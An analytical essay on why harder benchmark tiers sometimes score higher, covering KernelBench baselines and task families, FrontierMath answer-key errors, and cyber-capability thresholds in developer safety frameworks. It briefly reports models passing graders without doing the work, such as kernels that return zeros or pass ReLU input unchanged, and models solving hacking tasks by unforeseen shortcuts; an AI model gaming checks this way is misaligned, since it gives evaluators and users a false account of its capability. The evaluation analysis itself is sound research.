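R1's score on tier 2 is three times its score on tier 1. Treating the tasks as a random sample, as Miller does, the variance of the gap is

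0.12 × 0.88/100 + 0.36 × 0.64/100 = 0.0011 + 0.0023 = 0.0034,

which gives a standard error of 5.8 points. The gap of 24 points is 4.1 standard errors. If the two tiers were equally hard for R1, tier 2 would lead by this much less than once in 10,000 samples. The largest inversion on the MLE-bench leaderboard was only 0.9 standard errors by the same kind of calculation. o1's gap between tiers 1 and 2 is 2.7 standard errors. The other inversions in the table are within the range of chance, including o1's two-point lead on tier 3 over tier 1.

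The correctness scores show where R1's inversion arises.

| Model | Measure | Tier 1 | Tier 2 | Tier 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 | correct | 67% | 62% | 8% |
| | correct and faster | 12% | 36% | 2% |
| OpenAI o1 | correct | 55% | 56% | 56% |
| | correct and faster | 10% | 24% | 12% |
| DeepSeek V3 | correct | 43% | 6% | 30% |
| | correct and faster | 6% | 4% | 8% |

R1 wrote slightly fewer correct programs in tier 2 than in tier 1, as the labels would suggest. But 58% of its correct tier 2 programs beat the baseline, compared with 18% in tier 1. For o1 the shares are 43% and 18%. For both models, the sequences of operations in tier 2 were about as easy to get right as the single operations in tier 1, and much easier to speed up.

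V3 has a different inversion, in correctness rather than speed. It wrote correct programs for 30% of whole architectures but only 6% of short sequences, a gap of 3.5 standard errors. This may be because the model is allowed to choose which parts of the PyTorch code to replace. A whole architecture has many small parts, so the model can rewrite some and leave the rest alone. *Dr. Kernel* (2026), a paper on training models to write kernels, describes a program whose new kernel accounted for only 0.014% of the GPU's running time.

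### Why sequences are easier to speed up

A GPU has a large, slow memory and a small, fast one. In eager mode, PyTorch reads the input of each operation from slow memory, does the calculation and writes the result back. In a sequence such as a matrix multiplication, an addition and a simple function, it writes every intermediate result to slow memory and then reads it again. Fusion merges the operations into a single kernel, which can keep intermediate results in fast memory and write only the final one to slow memory. This can save time even if the model's code performs none of the individual operations faster than PyTorch does. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, for example, merged a multiplication, a division, a sum and a scaling step into one kernel that ran 2.6 times as fast as the baseline.

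A single matrix multiplication offers no such saving. PyTorch runs it with a library that NVIDIA has tuned for its own chips. On the standard matrix multiplication task, o1's program took 3.39 milliseconds and PyTorch took 0.397. After Ouyang and colleagues showed o1 examples of optimisation techniques, its time fell to 2.46 milliseconds, still about six times PyTorch's.

Not all single operations are so well tuned. One tier 1 task asks for GELU, a function that the task's PyTorch baseline computes in seven separate steps. GPT-5.5 merged them and got an 8.5x speedup. The room a baseline leaves for improvement therefore matters more than the number of operations, which is only a rough guide to it. *Dr. Kernel* similarly says in a footnote that tier 2 is "not necessarily harder" for current models than the other tiers.

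*Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization* (2025) flags at least 15 of the first 29 tier 2 tasks as having an inefficient baseline, which leaves room for improvement.

For weaker models, correctness can matter more than room for improvement. *Correct First, Fast Second* (2026) tested a small model with about 7 billion parameters on ten tier 2 tasks. Without an agent to plan the work and retry, the model solved none. Its merged kernels did not compile, and its more conservative rewrites subtly changed the calculation.

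### Changing the baseline

PyTorch also has a compiler, torch.compile, which merges operations automatically. Measured against the compiler's default setting, the same R1 programs score 38% on tier 1, 37% on tier 2 and 2% on tier 3. Changing only the baseline removes the inversion.

With the compiled baseline, R1's inversion vanished because its tier 1 score more than tripled, while its tier 2 score rose by only a point. Compiled code has a small fixed overhead each time it runs. On tasks as short as many of those in tier 1, this overhead can make the compiled baseline slower than the eager one, and therefore easier to beat. The compiler can also reduce the advantage in tier 2 by merging the operations itself. That happened to some extent for o1, whose tier 2 score fell from 24% to 19%.

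Ouyang and colleagues also tried other compiler settings.

| Baseline for R1's programs | Tier 1 | Tier 2 | Tier 2 minus tier 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eager | 12% | 36% | +24 points |
| Compiled, default | 38% | 37% | −1 |
| Compiled, "cudagraphs" | 42% | 52% | +10 |
| Compiled, "max-autotune" | 42% | 29% | −13 |
| Compiled, "max-autotune" without CUDA graphs | 38% | 32% | −6 |
| Compiled, "reduce-overhead" | 42% | 28% | −14 |

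The inversion returns with the "cudagraphs" setting, which records the operations and replays them without merging them. With the more aggressive settings, tier 2 becomes the harder tier, as labelled. No single baseline is correct, because R1's tier 2 programs would help someone who runs PyTorch in eager mode but would often give no gain to someone who already uses the compiler.

The scores also depend on the GPU. Ouyang and colleagues ran the same R1 programs on six types of NVIDIA GPU, each time comparing them with eager PyTorch on that GPU. The tier 2 score was 36% on the L40S, the chip used for the main results, and 47% on the A10G. The score changed because some programs were faster than PyTorch on one chip and slower on another. Attempt noise did not contribute, since R1 wrote no new programs. The inversion appeared on all six chips, with gaps from 21 to 35 points.

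### Thirty-four versions of one task

The figure of 4.1 standard errors assumes that the tasks are independent, but many tier 1 tasks are closely related. *KernelBench*, Stanford Scaling Intelligence's introduction to the benchmark, explains that the group wrote examples of each kind of operation and had a language model generate variants. For example, a convolution, which slides a small filter over an image or other data, could have one, two or three dimensions and equal or unequal sides, and could be "transposed". V3 never produced a correct program for a group of 34 convolution variants in tier 1, even with 100 attempts at each.

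If a model cannot write one of these programs, it probably cannot write the others. The 34 results therefore carry much less information than 34 results on unrelated tasks. Suppose that a tier has n tasks, k of which form one family, and that the results of any two tasks in the family have a correlation of ρ. This is 0 if the results are unrelated and 1 if the tasks always succeed or fail together. With one attempt per task and a true success rate of m for every task, the variance of the tier's score is

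m(1 − m) × [n + k(k − 1)ρ] / n².

The first term in the brackets is what independent tasks would give. The second counts the pairs of related tasks, each of which adds to the variance. Without the family, the variance would be m(1 − m)/n, so the tier gives as much information as

n² / [n + k(k − 1)ρ]

independent tasks. This is its effective sample size. The table applies the formula to R1's 12% on tier 1, with n = 100 and k = 34.

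| Correlation within the family | Effective number of tasks | Standard error of the tier 1 score | Gap to tier 2, in standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 3.2 points | 4.1 |
| 0.1 | 47 | 4.7 | 3.6 |
| 0.5 | 15 | 8.4 | 2.5 |
| 1 | 8 | 11.4 | 1.9 |

Even a weak correlation halves the effective number of tasks, because it applies to all 561 pairs that 34 tasks form. In the last row, a third of the score depends on a single outcome, so averaging over the other 66 tasks does little to reduce its variance.

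The last row is probably too pessimistic for R1. R1 wrote correct programs for 67 tier 1 tasks, and only 66 are outside the family, so it must have got at least one of the family's 34 tasks right. Another check is to leave the family out. If none of R1's 12 successes came from it, R1 beat the baseline on 18% of the other 66 tasks, and tier 2 would still lead by 18 points, or 2.6 standard errors.

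A large family also affects the score itself. V3 wrote correct programs for 43% of tier 1 tasks, but for about 65% of those outside the family. If the group had generated ten convolutions instead of dozens, V3 would have looked considerably better at single operations.

Tier 2 also has families of related tasks. A script assembled each task from one main operation, such as a multiplication or a convolution, and two to five simpler ones. The same trick therefore helps on many of the tasks, which widens the uncertainty further and makes cluster-adjusted intervals necessary. Stanford AIMS's *KernelBench* includes per-task correctness results from 19 models and methods, which researchers could use to estimate the correlations between tasks. Estimating them for fast_1 would also require running times.

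These families make the sampling calculation weaker evidence, and the comparison of baselines is more convincing. Switching from eager PyTorch to a compiled baseline moves R1's gap by 14 to 38 points, depending on the compiler setting. The tasks and programs stay the same, so an unlucky choice of tasks cannot explain the change.

### Repairs and additions

METR found faults in the tasks within days of the paper's release. It removed 45 of the 250 tasks for its own study, *Measuring Automated Kernel Engineering*. In some, all outputs lay between −0.01 and 0.01 and the grader accepted errors of up to 0.01, so a program that returned only zeros could pass. In others, the output barely depended on the input, so a program could store the answer in advance.

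METR left out a fourth tier of 20 language models, which Ouyang and colleagues had not tested either, and added a fifth with 14 tasks from more recent systems such as DeepSeek-V3. It also replaced fast_1 with the average speedup, counting a task as 1 if the model failed to speed it up. With o3-mini and up to 300 attempts per task, METR's agent reached an average of 1.81. This figure cannot be added to the fast_1 series, because an average speedup depends on how large each gain is.

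Stanford Scaling Intelligence's *KernelBench v0.1* describes a revision by the benchmark's own makers. (It gives the number of tasks METR removed as 43.) Dozens of tasks in tiers 1 and 2 had finished within microseconds on an H100, a faster NVIDIA chip, so most of the measured time was the delay in starting a kernel. The makers enlarged the inputs until each task took between 1 and 15 milliseconds. The time for ReLU, a function that replaces negative numbers with zero, rose from 0.013 to 6.97 milliseconds.

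This change could have reduced the inversion, because eager PyTorch starts a new kernel for every operation, and on tiny tasks a merged program gains partly by avoiding the delay of starting each one. The group also repaired tier 2 sequences whose steps cancelled out. Ecosyste.ms' *KernelBench*, a copy of the project's documentation from early 2026, still lists v0.1 as the latest version.

Some faults remained after the revision. *KernelBench-Verified* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) found three tier 2 tasks whose correct output is always zero. A model can return zeros without doing the calculation and score a speedup of 30 to 200 times. These tasks can add at most three points to the tier 2 score, far less than the size of the inversion.

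### Does tier 2 still lead?

For strong models measured against eager PyTorch, tier 2 still has the highest fast_1. The table includes results from *Dr. Kernel*, from Zhang, Yu and colleagues, and from *CUDA Agent* (Dai, Wu and colleagues, 2026). The papers differ in how many attempts they allow and how they select among those attempts, so only scores from the same paper are comparable.

| Paper | Model | Baseline | Tier 1 | Tier 2 | Tier 3 |
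|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Dr. Kernel* | GPT-5 | eager | 19.5% | 46.7% | 21.0% |
| | | compiled | 18.6% | 22.1% | 14.0% |
| *CUDA Agent* | Claude Opus 4.5 | eager | 88% | 97% | 82% |
| | | compiled | 72% | 69% | 50% |
| | Gemini 3 Pro | eager | 90% | 91% | 76% |
| | | compiled | 72% | 76% | 52% |
| | GLM 4.6 | eager | 57% | 43% | 24% |
| | | compiled | 32% | 11% | 10% |
| *KernelBench-Verified* | GPT-5.5 | eager, faster setting | 52% | 64.9% | 32% |
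| | Claude Opus 4.8 | eager, faster setting | 34% | 58.8% | 24% |

Tier 2 leads in all 13 of *Dr. Kernel*'s eager results and for all seven models that Zhang, Yu and colleagues tested. Those seven leads range from 1.8 to 3.6 standard errors if the tasks are independent. Judging by a ReLU input of 1.6 billion numbers, the tasks were the enlarged ones, so kernel launch delays cannot be the main cause of the inversion.

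Against the compiled baseline, most of these leads again shrink or disappear. GPT-5's lead falls from 27 points to 3.5, which is well within what chance could produce, and Claude Opus 4.5's becomes a three-point lead for tier 1. Gemini 3 Pro's lead grows, but only from one point to four, which is also within what chance could produce.

Weaker models often don't show the inversion. GLM 4.6 and two others in Dai and colleagues' comparison scored highest on tier 1 against both baselines. On Huawei's Ascend chips, *Compaction-Aware Reinforcement Learning For Ascend Triton Kernel Generation* (2026) reports scores of 23%, 7% and 0% on tiers 1, 2 and 3 for a specially trained model. The model wrote correct programs for 73% of tier 1 but 35% of tier 2, so most of its tier 2 programs failed before speed mattered. Dai and colleagues' own agent, by contrast, beat eager PyTorch on 99% of tier 1 and 100%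 of tier 2. Both scores are too close to the maximum for the difference between them to be meaningful.

The order of the tiers also depends on how large a speedup counts as a success. The table shows GPT-5's scores against eager PyTorch in *Dr. Kernel*.

| Required speedup | Tier 1 | Tier 2 |
|---|---|---|
| more than 1 | 19.5% | 46.7% |
| more than 1.2 | 16.5% | 28.6% |
| more than 1.5 | 12.5% | 13.1% |
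| more than 2 | 11.0% | 3.0% |

All 13 entries with an inversion at a threshold of 1 have none at a threshold of 2. Merging steps often gives a modest speedup, while tier 1 has a few tasks with very inefficient baselines. In one of these tasks, PyTorch multiplies by a matrix that is zero everywhere off its diagonal, and a program that skips the zeros runs 13 times as fast.

Ranking the tiers by average speedup gives yet another order. GPT-5.5's correct programs in *KernelBench-Verified* have average speedups of 0.90, 0.85 and 0.92 in tiers 1, 2 and 3, the reverse of the fast_1 ranking. Tier 2 has the highest fast_1 score but the lowest average speedup because its slower programs fall further below the baseline than its faster ones rise above it.

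Zhang, Yu and colleagues made two changes to the test. They turned on a PyTorch setting called TF32, which makes the baseline faster by speeding up multiplication on recent chips. This cut at least one model's speedup by half or more on 37 tier 2 tasks and 16 tier 1 tasks. They also checked the programs on new inputs, including negative numbers. GPT-5.5's program for the ReLU task had recorded a speedup of 374 by returning its input unchanged, which is correct when every number is positive. The new inputs exposed at least one faulty program on 26 tier 1 tasks, but on only 7 in tier 2. The faster baseline therefore narrows the inversion by mostly lowering tier 2's scores, while the stricter check widens it by mostly lowering tier 1's.

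Switching from TF32 to BF16, a less precise number format, also raises GPT-5.5's average speedup on tier 2 from 0.85 to 1.63, the highest of the three tiers. The chip multiplies faster in BF16, so moving data to and from memory takes up a larger share of the time, and merging steps to avoid that movement saves a larger share too. On one sequence of five operations, GPT-5.5 used the same merging strategy in both formats, but its program ran at about a fifth of PyTorch's speed with TF32 and 1.7 times PyTorch's speed with BF16.

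## FrontierMath: wrong answer keys and scores near the ceiling

FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark from Epoch AI, shows more clearly than the earlier cases how wrong answer keys and scores near 100% affect the order of tiers. MLE-bench also has leaked and faulty competitions, and the leading models have solved AISI's easier hacking tasks, but the tiers in those benchmarks differ in other ways too. FrontierMath problems all have the same limit of 1 million tokens and the same scoring, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*. The model can run Python code before it submits an answer, which is often a single whole number. It gets one point if the answer matches the key and none otherwise.

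Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* describes tiers 1 to 3 as ranging from undergraduate problems to exploratory problems for an advanced graduate student, and tier 4 as research-level mathematics. Epoch AI gives tiers 1 to 3 a single score as one base set, so this section compares that set with tier 4.

In June 2026, Epoch AI released a second version of FrontierMath after finding errors in 42% of the problems. OpenAI, which funded the benchmark, had found more errors than expected while testing its models, according to *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (2026), an article by the Chinese technology outlet 量子位 (QbitAI). Epoch AI then had GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 look for suspect problems, and mathematicians checked each one.

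| | Tiers 1–3 | Tier 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Original problems | 300 | 50 |
| Corrected | 123 (41%) | 12 (24%) |
| Removed | 5 (2%) | 7 (14%) |
| Problems now | 295 | 43 |
| Public examples | 10 | 2 |
| Private, used for scores | 285 | 41 |

The overall error rates are similar, 43% in tiers 1–3 and 38% in tier 4, but Epoch AI removed a much larger share of tier 4. If the 12 removals had fallen at random among the 350 problems, the chance of seven or more landing in tier 4 would have been less than 1 in 1,000. The difference may be because research-level problems are harder to repair.

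### How a wrong key limits a score

Suppose the grader rejects the right answer on a share e of a tier's problems. A perfect solver then scores 1 − e. A solver with a success rate of m on sound problems scores

m × (1 − e),

provided that it does equally well on the faulty problems and never gives the wrong answer the key asks for. With two wrong keys in a tier of 41, for example, nobody can score above 95.1% by answering correctly.

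How much the errors in FrontierMath lowered scores depends on how many of them caused right answers to be marked wrong, because a correction can be a minor repair that changes no one's score. The table shows three possibilities for the original version, with the scores of a hypothetical model that can solve 80% of tiers 1–3 and 76% of tier 4.

| Problems on which the right answer counted as wrong | Highest possible score, tiers 1–3 | Highest possible score, tier 4 | Model's score, tiers 1–3 | Model's score, tier 4 |
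|---|---|---|---|---|
| All corrected and removed problems | 57.3% | 62.0% | 45.9% | 47.1% |
| Half the corrected and all the removed | 77.8% | 74.0% | 62.3% | 56.2% |
| Only the removed | 98.3% | 86.0% | 78.7% | 65.4% |

In the first row, the errors create an inversion, although the model is actually four points better on tiers 1–3. In the last row, they widen the same four-point lead to 13 points. They could also hide a real inversion. A model that solved 76% of tiers 1–3 and 80% of tier 4 would score 74.7% on tiers 1–3 and 68.8% on tier 4. The errors favour tier 4 only if right answers had been marked wrong on more than about 73% of the corrected problems.

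Epoch AI had already found an error of this kind in January 2026. Its *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* describes a tier 4 problem with a faulty grader, which gave no credit to GPT-5 Pro and four versions of GPT-5.2 even though they had solved it. A second tier 4 problem had an error in its statement. Epoch AI corrected the statement and reran every model that had scored over 10% on the tier, and only two solved the corrected problem.

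Lost connections also lower the maximum possible score. When Epoch AI tested Gemini 3 Pro, some problems still failed to complete after at least ten retries, and Epoch AI marked them wrong. This affected 10 of 290 problems in tiers 1–3 and 3 of 48 in tier 4, so the model could score at most 96.6% and 93.8%, respectively. It scored 38% and 19%, and too few problems were lost to explain the gap.

When no model ever gets a problem right, the problem may be very hard or its answer key may be wrong, and more attempts cannot show which. In *Less than 70 percent of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models*, Epoch AI pooled more than 120 runs of various models on the original tiers 1–3. Together, the runs had solved 165 of 290 problems, or 57%, at least once. Thirty-two runs of GPT-5 added only one problem that no other run had solved. This plateau could reflect the limit of the models' ability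 or the wrong keys, because 57% is also the highest possible score if every faulty problem rejected right answers. The two figures probably match partly by coincidence, since some of the faults may have been harmless.

### Scores before and after the revision

In October 2025, GPT-5 Pro solved six of the original tier 4's 48 private problems (13%) in each of two runs, one through its web app and one with Epoch AI's usual software, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*. On the revised tier, it solved eight of 41 (19.5%), according to LLM Reference's *FrontierMath Tier 4*, a leaderboard that draws on Epoch AI's data file.

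The score rose by seven points, but two points could come from the smaller number of problems alone, because six successes out of 41 is 14.6%. The other five points come from two more solved problems. The grader that Epoch AI fixed in January accounts for one, if nothing else changed. The second could be due to a repaired problem or luck, since Epoch AI ran the model again. The two runs in October had only four solved problems in common, so GPT-5 Pro's results on individual problems varied a good deal between runs.

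Scores from the two versions therefore don't belong in one ranking. But the leaderboard lists an entry for GPT-5.5 Pro, dated April 2026, with a score of 39.6% among the results on the revised tier. That score matches 19 correct answers on the old version's 48 problems and cannot come from a single run on the revised version's 41.

The original version also contains an inversion that the overall scores don't show. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports that GPT-5.4 Pro scored 50% on tiers 1–3 and 38% on tier 4. OpenAI has the solutions to most of the problems, and Epoch AI withholds the rest, which makes it possible to check whether access to the solutions has inflated a model's score.

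| GPT-5.4 Pro, original version | Tiers 1–3 | Tier 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Solutions available to OpenAI | 52% of 237 | 25% of 28 |
| Solutions withheld | 42% of 53 | 55% of 20 |
| All private problems | 50% of 290 | 38% of 48 |

On the problems with withheld solutions, tier 4 scores 13 points higher, but the standard error of that gap is also about 13 points, so it could easily be chance. Someone who published only these results, because they are the most trustworthy, would have reported an inversion. Epoch AI found no statistically significant difference between these problems and the others in either part of the benchmark.

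### A one-point inversion

On the revised version, Epoch AI's own data put Claude Fable 5 at about 88% on tier 4 and 87% on tiers 1–3. The tier 4 score corresponds to 36 of 41 problems. By the same calculation as for the other benchmarks, the variance of the gap is

0.878 × 0.122/41 + 0.87 × 0.13/285 = 0.0026 + 0.0004 = 0.0030,

which gives a standard error of 5.5 points. The inversion is less than a fifth of that. Even if Fable 5's true success rate were five points lower on research-level problems, tier 4 would come out ahead nearly one time in five.

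One more failed problem would have lowered Fable 5's score to 35 of 41 (85.4%) and restored the expected order. Published scores for the model also differ by one problem. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* lists it at 87.8% (36 of 41) on the revised tier 4, while 量子位 gives 90.2% (37 of 41).

Tier 4 may also really be easier than its label suggests. Its problems are based on weeks of research, but the grader checks only the answer, which a model may reach by a shorter route. According to Epoch AI, GPT-5.4 Pro was the first model to solve a particular tier 4 problem, apparently by finding a 2011 preprint that let it skip much of the intended work. The problem's author had not known of the preprint. OpenAI's hacking challenges had the same weakness. Fable 5's one-point lead is far too small to show whether such shortcuts are more common in tier 4.

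### When both tiers are nearly solved

When tier 4 appeared in July 2025, the best model scored about 5%. The table shows results from autumn 2026, with the number of solved problems worked out from the percentages.

| Model | Run started | Tier 4 score | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | September 29 | 100% | all |
| GPT-6 Astra | August 30 | 97.6% | 40 of 41 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | September 22 | 95.0% | 38 of 40 |
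| GPT-6 Sol | September 22 | 90.0% | 36 of 40 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | September 1 | 87.8% | 36 of 41 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | September 29 | 80.5% | 33 of 41 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | October 13 | 78.0% | 32 of 41 |

No whole number of correct answers out of 41 gives 95.0% or 90.0%, so one problem probably went unscored in each of those runs. LLM Reference also picks each model's best result from several settings, which favours lucky runs. GPT-6 Astra's best result came at medium effort, while most of the other models in the table did best at their maximum setting. The models fail so few problems that one or two can change which setting scores highest.

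Because GPT-6.1 Sol has a perfect score on tier 4, it will show an inversion if it misses even one of the 285 problems in tiers 1–3. GPT-6 Astra will show one if it misses at least seven, because 278 of 285 is 97.54%, just below its tier 4 score of 97.56% (40 of 41). A model could thus solve nearly every problem in both sets and still appear to be better at research mathematics than at undergraduate problems.

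The formula from item response theory shows why the order becomes less informative as models improve. Suppose tier 4 is one unit harder on the difficulty scale, so that the odds of solving a typical problem are 2.7 times lower than in tiers 1–3. In the table, that difference stays fixed while the model's ability increases. The model gets one attempt at each of the 285 problems in tiers 1–3 and the 41 in tier 4.

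| True success rate, tiers 1–3 | True success rate, tier 4 | True gap | Chance of an inversion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 62% | 38% | 24 points | 0.1% |
| 90% | 77% | 13 | 2% |
| 97% | 92% | 5 | 14% |
| 99% | 97% | 2 | 32% |

The noise also shrinks near the ceiling, but the score gap shrinks faster. Tier 4 is harder by the same amount in the last row as in the first, yet its score is higher almost a third of the time. The same happens near 0%, where OpenAI's early models scored on collegiate and professional hacking challenges.

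Faulty problems also account for a growing share of failures as models improve. If the audit of tiers 1–3 caught nine out of ten errors, the 128 it found would leave about 14 undiscovered. If all 14 cause right answers to be marked wrong, they would account for a little over a third of the roughly 37 problems that Fable 5 failed. They could account for all 14 failures of a stronger model that scored 95%. At that point the score would measure how well the mathematicians had checked the problems, and the order of the tiers would depend on where the remaining errors were.

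Tier 4 provides some evidence against this explanation. 量子位 reports that GPT-6 Astra solved the last problem that no AI had solved, so for every problem, at least one model has now matched the answer key. Neither this nor GPT-6.1 Sol's 100% would have been possible if any problem's key rejected every answer. Astra's single failure therefore looks like an ordinary mistake. But a matching answer doesn't prove that the key is right, because a model can make the same error as the problem's author. If a problem is ambiguous, one model could also match the key while another fails because it read the problem differently.

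Epoch AI has declared tier 4 saturated. Its newer benchmark, described in *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), has no answer key. It consists of 68 open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, each written in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check proofs. A model succeeds if its proof or disproof passes the check. The statements can still contain errors, particularly the 18 that an AI translated into Lean for the benchmark. An error could make a problem easier as well as harder, since a false version of a true conjecture may have a simple counterexample.

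Scores are now near zero. With a budget of $300 per problem, GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68 problems and the other four models solved none. In further attempts, many with larger budgets, Astra solved three more. It disproved one of the original two in all six attempts, but solved two of the additional three in only one of three attempts each.

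## When a threshold decision rests on a few hard tasks

On FrontierMath, one or two problems can change which tier scores higher. In tests of hacking ability, one or two tasks can also affect whether a developer adds safeguards before releasing a model, because developers compare results on their hardest tasks with capability thresholds. The thresholds are described in words, so someone has to judge which scores meet them. The Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), a report from an industry body, says clear thresholds for hacking are inherently difficult to set because new flaws keep appearing, old ones get patched, and the same skills serve attackers and defenders.

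### How developers use their hardest tiers

OpenAI's policy on severe risks, the Preparedness Framework, has a "High" level of hacking ability and a "Critical" level above it. In April 2025, OpenAI ruled that o3 and o4-mini were below High because neither model succeeded sufficiently on the professional CTF challenges, and neither could complete a realistic cyber-range task unless OpenAI supplied part of the solution code. o3 had scored 59% on the professional tier. OpenAI did not say what score would have been sufficient, so outsiders cannot calculate how likely a different set of challenges would have been to change the ruling.

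Google calls its main thresholds critical capability levels. It also sets lower "alert thresholds" to warn that a model may reach a critical level before the next full assessment. According to Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025), Gemini 3 Pro solved 11 of the 12 hardest tasks in a suite of 50, up from 6 for the Gemini 2.5 models, and this put it over the alert threshold. Google then tested it on 13 newer tasks, each a simulated attack with several stages, and it completed none of them. After experts reviewed the results, Google concluded that the model was below the critical level.

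Google counts a task as solved if any attempt succeeds, and it makes 10 to 200 attempts, depending on the model and the task. A model with a 2% chance of success per attempt would solve a task 18% of the time with 10 attempts and 98% of the time with 200, so the number of attempts can matter as much as the choice of tasks.

Version 3.1 of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) allows alert thresholds to draw on expert judgement and other information as well as scores. If a model reaches an alert threshold but Google judges it far from the critical level, Google may change the alert threshold. That makes sense if the test behind the old threshold has become too easy, but it also lets the company change a threshold that a model has just crossed. ConductAtlas, a service that tracks companies' documents, reports in its *Cyber Alert Threshold Disclosure* that Gemini 3.1 Pro also reached the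 alert threshold but not the critical level.

OpenAI's High level can also serve partly as an early warning. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-5.5 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* describes it as a conservative posture that "canary thresholds" may trigger before anyone has shown that the model would cause severe harm.

Anthropic tracked hacking ability in 2025 without a formal threshold, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025). It grouped its main challenges by skill: 22 in cryptography, 15 in web security, 9 in exploitation, 8 in reverse engineering and 4 in network attacks. Scoring each skill separately makes a shift in the mix of tasks easy to see, but with only four network challenges, each one changes the network score by 25 percentage points. Anthropic used a hard subset of SWE-bench Verified to test Claude Opus 4's autonomy.

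### Zero out of four

Pattern Labs, a security company now called Irregular, tested o3, o4-mini and GPT-5 for OpenAI. Its challenges covered avoiding detection, attacking simulated networks, and finding and exploiting software flaws. GPT-5 had 50 turns for each challenge, and Pattern Labs ran each challenge several times.

| Model | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 16 of 19 | 7 of 13 | 0 of 4 |
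| o4-mini | 14 of 19 | 9 of 13 | 0 of 4 |
| GPT-5 | 17 of 18 | 8 of 14 | 0 of 4 |

The total is 36 challenges each time, so Pattern Labs may have moved one from easy to medium between April and August 2025. Moving one from medium to hard would have mattered more. If one of the medium challenges that GPT-5 solved had been labeled "hard", GPT-5 would have scored 20% on the hard tier instead of zero.

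OpenAI reports that GPT-5's failure on the hard challenges led Pattern Labs to conclude that the model would give only limited assistance to a moderately skilled attacker. Suppose that GPT-5 could solve a share q of all the challenges that might have carried the "hard" label. The chance that it fails four randomly chosen ones is

(1 − q)^4.

If q is 30%, the chance of four failures is 0.7^4, or 24%. The usual 95% confidence interval extends up to the q at which this chance falls to 2.5%, which is 60%. (A one-sided bound, like the 14% given earlier for zero out of 20, would be 53%.) So a model that solves most challenges of this kind could still fail all four.

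By the same standard, a tester would need a model to fail 11 out of 11 hard challenges to rule out a success rate of 30%, and 36 out of 36 to rule out 10%. Google's zero out of 13 is consistent with a success rate of up to 25%. The three zeros in the table presumably come from the same four challenges, so they can't be combined into zero out of 12.

A rule that requires a certain number of successes has its own error rates. The table gives the chance that a model passes each of three such rules.

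| Share of such challenges the model can solve | At least 1 of 4 | At least 3 of 4 | At least 30 of 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 34% | 0.4% | under 0.1% |
| 30% | 76% | 8% | under 0.1% |
| 50% | 94% | 31% | 0.1% |
| 70% | 99% | 65% | 31% |
| 90% | over 99.9% | 95% | 99.9% |

The last two rules both require a model to solve three quarters of the tier. A model that can solve half of such tasks passes 31% of the time with four tasks and almost never with forty. Requiring only one success out of four makes missing a capable model unlikely, but it also flags a third of models that can solve only one task in ten. With four tasks, a developer can't reduce one kind of error without greatly increasing the other.

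Pattern Labs had more evidence than the count. In its own account of the test, Irregular describes combining scores with a close reading of what the model did. GPT-5 sometimes identified the right approach but did not pursue it, either because it did not expect the approach to work or because it turned to simpler ideas. That is a good reason to doubt its reliability as an attacker's tool, and a score of zero alone would not have revealed it. The medium tier also provides some evidence. GPT-5 solved 57% of the medium challenges, so if hard ones are at least as difficult for it, its true success rate on them is probably not much above 57%, though this barely narrows the range.

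The conclusion is also less secure because GPT-5 made significant progress on hard challenges that it did not finish. With more turns or a better agent program, it might have solved one or two instead of none. Transcripts can show how close the model came on these four challenges, but they are weak evidence of how it would do on four others.

Three months later, Reworr, Petrov and Volkov (*GPT-5 at CTFs*, 2025) entered GPT-5 in elite hacking competitions. In one of the year's hardest, it finished 25th, ahead of 93% of the human participants and between the teams ranked third and seventh in the world. This shows that a model can fail four hard challenges and still perform very well on other hard ones. It doesn't refute Pattern Labs, because a competition puzzle differs from a defended company network.

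In Irregular's *Frontier Model Performance on Offensive-Security Tasks*, the leading models' average score on a hard tier stays near zero until mid-2025 and reaches about 60% by late autumn. Newer models and better agent programs both contributed, so GPT-5 could not necessarily have scored 60% in August. But anyone who relied on GPT-5's zero in August for a decision about later models would soon have been wrong.

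### Four errors and how to tell them apart

When the hardest tier has only a few tasks, a capable model can fail them and be wrongly judged below the threshold. More attempts can reveal the error if the model sometimes succeeds at those tasks. Otherwise, the tester needs new tasks.

A single easy task mislabeled "hard" can cause a false alarm. If each task has a 10% chance of being far easier than its label suggests, a tier of four has a 34% chance of including at least one such task, and a tier of forty has a 99% chance. A rule that reacts to any success is therefore more likely to produce a false alarm as the tier grows. Evaluators can guard against this by inspecting how the model solved each task. Gemini 3 Pro solved 11 of 12 hard tasks, two of them through shortcuts that the designers had not foreseen. Google's experts read the transcripts, judged that the shortcuts made the tasks only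 slightly easier, and counted both. Without them, the score would have been 9 of 12, still well above the earlier models' 6.

Hard tasks are expensive to run, so a tester may want to skip them when a model does badly on easier ones. Suppose the tester runs the hard tier only if the model solves at least 7 of 14 medium challenges. A model that can solve half of all medium challenges will miss this target 40% of the time, and the tester won't measure its ability on hard ones. In OpenAI's tests in 2024, several models solved some professional challenges but no collegiate ones, so a rule like this would have hidden their professional scores.

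Google's policy similarly lets it run lighter tests on a new version of a model it has already assessed, to confirm that the new version is still below a threshold. Whether this is safe depends on how well the lighter tests predict the results of the full set. Google could check this by occasionally running the full set on a version that the lighter tests had cleared. With Gemini 3 Pro, Google avoided the problem by concentrating on the 12 hardest tasks from the start.

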